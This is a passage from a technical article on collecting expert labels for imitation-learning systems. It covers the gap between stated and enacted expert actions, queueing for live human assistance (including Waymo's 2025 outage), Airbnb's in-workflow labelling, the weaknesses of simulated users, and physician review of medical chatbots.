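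- In 100 states, one engineer says what they would do next, and another takes over and acts. They choose the same step in 78.
- In a separate 100 states, two engineers each take over their own copy of the project and act. They choose the same step in 90.

About 10 of the 22 mismatches in the first group would therefore have occurred anyway, because engineers differ. The gap that comes from asking instead of doing is 90% − 78%, or 12 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

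gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of states. Here this is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √[(0.90 × 0.10)/100 + (0.78 × 0.22)/100] = 0.12 ± 0.10,

so the gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points. A gap of 2 points would hardly matter, while a gap of 22 would make the answers a poor substitute for actions. With 400 states in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 7 to 17 points. To show that a gap is below 5 points, a developer would need about 280 states per group even if both groups happened to agree exactly 90% of the time.

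The formula assumes that the states are independent, but ten states from the same run are not, because one misleading log can cause a mismatch in all of them. If the 100 states in each group came from only ten runs, and mismatches within a run had a correlation of 0.2, each group would give about as much information as 36 independent states. The interval would then be about −5 to 29 points.

The developer should also decide in advance what counts as the same step, such as whether restoring the deleted test matches restoring the whole file. Whoever compares the answers shouldn't know which one is hypothetical.

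#### Why different people should answer and act

One engineer should answer the question and a different one should take over in the same state. If the same engineer did both, they might remember their answer and act accordingly, and the gap would disappear from the results even though it would still exist in ordinary use. The pairs in the second group also have to consist of different people, because otherwise the differences between engineers would look like an effect of asking.

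If the system is supposed to imitate one particular person, that person has to do both. The developer can have the person act first and leave several weeks between the two, as the tuberculosis researchers in Delhi did. The two enacted answers in the second group need the same delay.

Stated answers can be inaccurate even when the gap is zero. Suppose engineers restore the test 90% of the time and do one other thing the remaining 10%. Two enacted answers then agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), but an engineer who always says "restore the test" agrees with an enacted answer in 90%. Stated answers can score higher on this measure than real actions do because they are more consistent, and this can hide a moderate bias.

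### Random error and shared bias

The developer has to look at the direction of the disagreements to tell whether more answers would solve the problem, because the rate of agreement doesn't show this.

Suppose all 22 mismatches in the first group are about whether to run the tests before editing the code. If in 11 of them the engineer said they would run the tests but the person in control didn't, and in the other 11 the reverse happened, the errors cancel. The stated answers then include "run the tests" as often as the real actions do, so a learner trained on many such answers will run the tests about as often as the engineers do.

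Now suppose that in 19 of the mismatches the engineer said they would run the tests but didn't, and in 3 the engineer said they wouldn't but did. A learner trained on these answers will run the tests 16 percentage points more often than the engineers do. If the direction of each mismatch were random, a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

The developer should repeat the count separately for each kind of state. An even split overall could come from engineers who overstate their caution in emergencies and understate it on quiet days, and both biases would reach the learner.

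For a quantity such as a steering angle, the expected squared error of an average of n independent answers is

b² + σ²/n,

where b is the bias that all the answers share and σ is the typical size of the random error. If b is 2 degrees and σ is 6, the random part is 2 degrees with 9 answers and only 0.2 with 900, but the bias is still 2 degrees.

For a choice between actions, as in the grid worlds, averaging works only if the right action is still the most common answer. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, model an expert whose answers are noisier in some states than in others. They define the *margin* as the probability of the expert's most likely answer minus the probability of the second most likely. If an expert gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the margin is 0.2. The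 majority of 15 independent answers is right about 79% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if something about the question reverses the two probabilities, the majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. The model treats the most likely answer as correct, so it does not protect against a bias that experts share.

Sekhari and colleagues also prove that with a noisy expert, learning from demonstrations alone can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task, while asking questions avoids this. Foster and colleagues found that an inconsistent expert is no reason to ask, but they compare the learner with how the expert actually acts, slips included, whereas Sekhari and colleagues want it to match the expert's best action every time. An expert who slips on 10% of steps gets through 50 steps without a slip only about once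 in 200 demonstrations, so recordings rarely include a faultless run.

### States the check cannot reach

The check leaves out states where nobody can safely take control, which is where the developer most needs hypothetical answers. The 78% agreement on saved software projects is little help in predicting what engineers would do while a live payment system is failing and customers are calling.

As a partial test, the developer could sort the checked states by their distance from the expert's demonstrations. If agreement is 85% in the nearest third and 70% in the farthest, it will probably be lower still in states farther away than any that were checked. Level agreement would be mildly reassuring, but some states can't be checked for reasons that distance doesn't capture, such as real danger or an angry customer. The developer could also move the checks closer to real conditions one step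 at a time, for example by adding a deadline and then a live caller, and see whether agreement falls.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Many experts answer "I cannot tell" and want the same detail | The description leaves out a cue they rely on | Add the detail and ask again |
| Many answer "I would not be here" | They are criticising the learner's earlier actions, or the description is wrong | Check the description, then ask what they would do after a handover |
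| Experts say that nothing they do would matter | The state is hopeless | Confirm this in a simulator if possible, drop the state, and ask about an earlier moment |
| Two enacted answers often differ | The experts work differently, or the definition of a match is too narrow | Choose one expert to imitate, or combine steps that have the same effect |
| Stated and enacted answers differ in no particular direction | Random error | Collect more answers |
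| Most differences run the same way | Shared bias | Fix the description if it explains the bias, and otherwise use enacted answers |
| Small changes in wording change the answers | Experts are guessing, or they read the question differently | Ask a few experts to explain how they understood it, then rewrite it |
| Agreement falls as states get stranger | The check doesn't carry over to the hardest states | Limit hypothetical answers to familiar states, and have the learner stop or hand over elsewhere |
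| Agreement is high, but the trained learner still does badly | The questions miss the states where it fails, or it can't see what the expert relied on | Choose new states from the failed runs, and compare what the expert saw with what the learner sees |

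## Systems that serve real users

In a laboratory, the developer can pause the task while the expert thinks. Once a system is deployed, the situations it reaches depend partly on how real users react to it. Those users may be waiting for an answer, and they may not want a stranger to read what they wrote. The developer also can't go back to find out how they would have responded if the system had acted differently.

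### Answering while the system waits

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other cities. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the company's "fleet response" agents, who answer queries that the driving software sends when it can't resolve a situation alone. This process, called *remote assistance*, resembles a hypothetical query, except that the car can act on the answer at once.

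On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area.

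According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told a public hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each request may have been sensible on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

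A car that stops to ask also changes the situation it is asking about, because traffic builds up behind it. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. One car might have to move before another could, which is hard to arrange if remote assistance treats every car separately.

Waymo's solution is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. One decision then replaces many separate questions, much as a developer needs fewer answers from experts by not asking about near-identical states. But if the shared decision is wrong, every car makes the same mistake.

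### How many experts a service needs

If a chatbot handled one million conversations a day and referred 0.1% of them to experts, and each referral took ten minutes, the experts would need about 167 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Referring 1% would take about 210 shifts.

Twenty-one shifts are enough if the experts work from logs, because they can catch up overnight. They aren't enough if users are waiting. Twenty-one shifts put seven experts on duty around the clock, who can handle 42 cases an hour, and nearly 42 arrive. Any busy spell then creates a queue that takes a very long time to clear. A standard queueing formula gives these average waits:

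| Experts always on duty | Shifts per day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | about 3 hours |
| 8 | 24 | about 6 minutes |
| 9 | 27 | about 2 minutes |
| 10 | 30 | about 40 seconds |

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate day and night, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. A live service therefore has to pay for experts who are sometimes idle.

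The San Francisco power cut violated the assumption that requests arrive independently, because it made many cars request help at once. If a faulty update tripled the chatbot's referrals for two hours, 125 cases would arrive each hour, but ten experts could handle only 60. About 130 people would be waiting by then, and the queue would take another seven hours to clear after referrals returned to their normal rate. The system therefore needs something safe to do when no answer comes, such as pulling over or telling the user that a person will reply later.

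Ten minutes may also be too little. An expert who joins a long conversation has to read it first, just as a driver needs time to take in the traffic before taking over.

### Customer-service staff who train the model

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a trial at Airbnb in which customer-service staff corrected a language model during their normal work. The model drafted two replies to a customer's message, and the staff member then:

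1. said which draft was better, and by how much
2. said whether they would use it, and why
3. rated how relevant the model's source documents were
4. added any information the model had lacked.

Forty staff labelled more than 5,000 cases, at about eleven per person per day. Customers expected a reply within hours, so the staff had time to label a case before the customer's situation changed.

The reviewers compared each label with the reply that the staff member actually sent. For example, if someone rejected a draft because of its formatting and then used the same formatting, that counted as a mismatch. This builds a comparison of stated and actual behaviour into ordinary work. The labels matched the replies much more often in the trial than in Airbnb's older process, in which people labelled logs and simulated data in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool:

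| Label | Older process | During live service |
|---|---|---|
| Which draft is better | 63.5% | 83.2% |
| Whether to use it | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Which documents are relevant | 43.6% | 92.3% |

In a second experiment, with about 2,000 cases, staff used the same tool either during the conversation or after it had ended, and the timing made almost no difference to these three labels. The improvement probably came from the better tool, or from asking the person who had handled the case, rather than from asking during the conversation.

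Timing did matter for the fourth step. Staff who noted missing information immediately were consistent 76.5% of the time, and those who noted it later 63.9%, perhaps because they forgot what they had looked up. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend noting missing information immediately, if the customer can wait a little, and adding the other labels after the reply.

The live labels also produced a slightly better model. On a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, the original model got 0.658, a model trained on labels from the older process got 0.691, and one trained on the live labels got 0.713. The test cases also came from the live system, which may favour the last model. More practically, the time between model updates fell from three months to weeks.

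#### The extra work

The median time for each of the four steps was one to two minutes, or about an hour a day for eleven cases. Using averages instead gives almost three hours, because a few cases took very long. Zhao and colleagues think the medians describe the effort better, and they report that staff who did the labelling stayed about as productive as those who did none. But the trial was short, and they warn that people may tire of the extra work over time.

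Their suggestions for a larger service include making the labels optional and asking mainly about cases where the model is uncertain. This biases the sample because it misses most of the mistakes the model makes confidently. The service can correct for this by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If it picks one in ten uncertain conversations and one in 10,000 of the rest, each uncertain conversation it picks counts as ten and each of the others counts as 10,000. The correction only works if every conversation has some chance of selection, so the service has to check some of the other conversations at random.

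#### Mistakes the customer never sees

At Airbnb, a staff member approved everything the customer received. Suppose the model drafts a message promising a refund that the customer isn't entitled to. The staff member deletes the promise, and the conversation carries on normally. The data then show what to write instead, but not how to deal with a customer who has already been promised the refund.

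Careful supervisors leave the same gap when they take over from a robot early. Approval rates and helpfulness scores from the supervised service are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would perform without supervision.

### Consent and privacy

When an expert reads a conversation, another person learns what the user wrote. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients gave informed consent and then chatted with AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live through screen sharing and could interrupt it for the patient's safety, but the patient couldn't see the physician. The patient's own doctor then received a transcript.

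Zhao and colleagues do not mention asking Airbnb's customers for consent. The customers had written to a support service, so they could expect its staff to read their messages. A customer who accepts this may still object to the messages being used to train a model.

Protecting users also changes which situations the experts see. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes Mo, a medical chatbot from the health company Alan. Patients choose whether to use it, and a doctor has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over. High-risk conversations are excluded. This is sensible for patients, but the doctors' corrections therefore include no high-risk cases and can't prepare the system to handle such cases later.

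Removing personal details can make a question unanswerable. If a patient gives the date of her last period and the developer blanks out all dates, the expert can't tell whether she is five weeks or five months pregnant. Moving every date in the conversation by the same number of days would hide the real dates and keep the gaps between them. Even then, an unusual illness or job may identify someone, so the developer should limit who can read the conversations.

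### When the expert changes a logged reply

Working from logs avoids the queue, but a log records only one version of events.

Suppose a customer tells a broadband company's chatbot that their connection keeps dropping. The chatbot's first four replies are about when this happens. In its fifth, it tells the customer to reset the router to its factory settings. In their sixth message, the customer complains that nothing connects any more and that the router requires a password. The next day, a technician reads the log and says that in the fifth reply they would have asked whether the connection also drops when the computer is plugged in by cable.

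The technician's question about cables is a good label for the fifth reply, because it depends only on the messages before it. But the customer's sixth message is about a reset that never happened in the technician's version. If the developer puts the question into the transcript and changes nothing else, the customer seems to answer it by complaining about a password. An expert who labels the next reply is then advising on a situation that makes no sense, and a learner trained on the transcript learns to expect such answers. A bigger archive doesn't help, for the reason Ortega and colleagues gave about fixed recordings.

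The developer can still get labels for the later turns by leaving the chatbot's fifth reply in place. The technician then says what they would write to a customer who has reset the router and is stuck at the password, perhaps that the password is printed on the back. DAgger requires this kind of answer because the chatbot led the customer to that point. Experts can label every reply in the log this way, as long as each label responds to the original history and the chatbot trains on the experts' replies instead of its own.

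These labels don't cover what happens after the technician's question, because the chatbot never asked it. To find out, the developer can train the chatbot on the new labels and redeploy it. It will start asking customers about cables, and experts can then label the new logs, which will contain the customers' real answers.

In the worst case, each batch fixes only one more reply, so a conversation with ten replies needs ten batches. That would take two and a half years with an update every three months, or ten weeks with an update every week. Until then, customers would receive the chatbot's bad advice.

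### Simulated users

A faster way to continue the conversation is to have a language model play the customer. The developer gives the model a description of the real customer from the log, and the model replies to the technician's question. But the log doesn't show what the customer would have found after plugging in a cable, so the model has to make that up.

A simulated customer's invented answer can still be useful. If the customer reports that the cable works fine, the technician can say what they would do next, and that label is correct for any real customer in the same position. But simulated customers may report a working cable much more often than real ones do, or describe it much more clearly, and the chatbot would then train on an unrepresentative mix of states.

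#### Customers who are too easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI system handles requests to an airline or an online shop. In the usual version, a language model plays the customer from written instructions. In this study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with the same AI system handling the requests.

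The system succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers were more polite and tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. People were also more likely to get annoyed and blame the system, while simulated customers tried something else.

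Four models were trained specifically to imitate users or sound human, and the system succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

Telling a simulator to act more like a person does not always make it more realistic overall. In a small test with 50 tasks, one model received a description of how people had behaved. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People from different groups scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

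The people in this study were also acting. They were paid to follow instructions and had no real flight to change, so real customers may differ from the simulators even more.

#### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer moved the system's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 shopping tasks of varying difficulty and had people do them. On the hardest tasks, the system had failed all five attempts with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five attempts, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

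Chance probably explains some of the first difference. The researchers picked those tasks because each had failed five times in a row, and a few would have gone better on a sixth try. But simulated users clearly differ from real ones in more than difficulty, so a developer can't correct the simulated results by subtracting a fixed number of points.

The simulations were also less accurate for some groups than others. The system succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who fills gaps in logs with simulated users would therefore get the least realistic conversations for people the system already serves badly.

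#### Replaying real sessions

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, studied the branching problem directly. They took 351 real sessions in which people worked with an AI system on things like apps, games and designs. A model, usually guided by a summary of the user's goals, requirements and style, then played each user in a new session with a different AI system.

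Many of the simulated users wrote plausible messages but were bad at judging the work. In one session, a user asked for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One AI system produced the image files, while another only wrote instructions for making them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Another simulated user told the AI system which line of code to fix, whereas the real user had only described what was going wrong.

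It can be hard to tell whether a simulated user has made a mistake. One real user chose alternate history as the topic for a new channel after the AI system suggested it. In the replay, the simulated user chose a channel about internet mysteries. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues count this as a major change of goal. But the real user had started without a topic and was open to suggestions, so they might have chosen internet mysteries too if they had seen a different list. There is no way to tell from the log, because it records their reaction to only one set of suggestions.

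No simulator was best at everything. The one that best predicted real users' preferences between AI systems ranked 30 of 36 pairs of systems correctly. Another simulator matched users' behavior much more closely but ranked only 26 pairs correctly.

Testing simulators is also difficult. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults, such as instructing the simulated user to approve broken work or to change its goal. Three existing sets of tests each caught only five or six. Their own set caught all ten, though they had designed both the faults and the tests. Even then, one group of measures gave better scores to conversations that had been cut off too early, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real ones.

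#### Using them anyway

These problems matter less if the simulated user only has to supply one message. In the broadband example, the developer could generate several replies to the technician's question: the cable works, the cable fails too, the customer has no cable, or the customer is fed up and wants an engineer. The technician then writes a response to each. Once real customers have answered the question in the next version of the chatbot, the developer can see how common each reply is and adjust the mix.

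Simulating the rest of the conversation is riskier because each invented message builds on the last. If the simulated user also decides whether the problem is solved, the learner may be rewarded for work that a real customer would reject. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend checking conclusions drawn from simulations by having people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones.

### Doctors who reply to someone else's conversation

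The largest public comparison of experts and models on given conversations comes from medicine. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. For each conversation, physicians wrote a *rubric*, a list of points that a good or bad reply would contain.

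There are about 48,000 such points, nearly ten per conversation, and the language model GPT-4.1 checks each reply against them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

OpenAI also had physicians write replies, with and without a model's draft. Physicians who edited drafts from September 2024 models improved them, while physicians who wrote without a draft got the lowest scores. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 on their own scored higher than the physicians. One of these models was also the grader, which may have given it an advantage.

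A successor, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026 and covers tasks that clinicians do at work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that other models scored between 36.1 and 48.1, and notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

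About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to find the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. If "hardest" means hardest for models, this selection should have lowered the models' scores, so it doesn't explain their lead.

#### An unfamiliar task

Physicians normally ask a question, hear the answer, examine the patient and ask something else. In HealthBench, they write one message in a conversation they didn't conduct, and nobody replies. Chatbots are built for this task. A rubric with ten points also favours long replies that mention everything, while busy doctors learn to write only the few sentences that matter. These scores therefore don't measure how well physicians treat patients.

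The results from HealthBench Professional suggest that working conditions make a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a bigger gap than the 4.4 points between GPT-5.4 on its own and the physicians. If a better set-up can add 11 points to a model's score, an awkward, unfamiliar one could easily take several points from a doctor's, even with unlimited time.

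Better evidence about unfamiliar tasks comes from Vedadi and colleagues, who compared a version of AMIE with clinicians in text chats. Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Under an unusual rule, everyone had to ask about the patient's symptoms and history but leave all medical advice to a more experienced physician. Physicians with a few years' experience followed this rule in 71.7% of chats, compared with 90.0% for AMIE and 91.7% for a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants often work under supervision, while physicians are used to telling patients what they think.

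The clinicians had no training in this kind of chat, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them. OpenAI could test how much the format matters in HealthBench by giving physicians feedback on 50 practice replies and seeing whether their scores go up. It could also recruit doctors who answer patients' messages every day.

If physicians' replies score low because the format is unfamiliar to them, a system trained to imitate those replies will learn their awkwardness and little of their skill. In that case, their real messages to patients would be better training data.

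### Judging replies instead of writing them

The developer could instead ask experts to judge the system's replies or to write rubrics, which avoids some of these problems. A physician may recognise a good chat message even with little practice writing one. Judges also don't have to predict their own behaviour, which removes the most direct cause of hypothetical bias.

Rubrics are also easier to reuse than labels that record what one physician would write, because a reply can differ from such a label and still be just as good. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics once, and a program can apply them to every new model.

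But judgements teach the system to produce replies that experts approve of, which may be replies that no expert would write. That is fine, or even better, if the aim is good medical advice and the experts' standards are sound, but it is a poor way to copy how a particular expert works. A choice between two drafts also shows only which is better, and both may be far from what the expert would do. At Airbnb, the staff's own replies showed what they would do, so it is worth saving both the replies and the judgements.

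Rubrics can also differ from practice, just as clinicians' answers to written cases do. A physician may list five warning signs that a good reply should ask about, but ask about only two of them in the clinic.

#### Editing a draft

Doctors who supervise AMIE do something between judging and acting. In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, AMIE wrote a medical note and a message to the patient after each chat. An experienced physician then edited both, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up appointment. The review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

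The physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of cases. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When less experienced physicians had written the draft, editing improved the diagnoses in 12 of 60 cases. Editing seems to add less when the draft is already good, which fits the HealthBench result that physicians could improve the older models' replies.

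It is unclear whether the editors or the independent physicians were right about the edits. The editors often shortened AMIE's long notes, and some had billing or the next doctor in mind, while the independent physicians may have been looking for something else. Several editors found the work demanding because they had to read a long note and check it against the conversation.

An approved draft is weak evidence of what the expert would have done. A physician may approve a message because it is acceptable, even though they would have written something very different. Reading a suggested diagnosis first may also make it harder to think of another. A simple check is to have some physicians write their own message before they see the draft, then compare the two.

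#### What judges still can't see

Like anyone else who works from logs, a judge doesn't know what the patient looked like, what the patient left out, or how the patient would have reacted to a better reply. Experts write each rubric for one point in one conversation, so they have to write another when the system's reply changes the course of the conversation.

Taking part in a conversation also seems to change how people rate it. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the people who had played customers rated the AI system as much less human-like than GPT-5.1 did when it rated the same conversations. This compares people with a model, so it doesn't show how people who only read the conversations would have rated the system. But a developer can easily include the users' ratings along with the experts'.

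Some of the physicians who supervised AMIE noticed the missing context themselves. They said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly, which the system didn't offer. They might have decided differently if they could have asked one more question.
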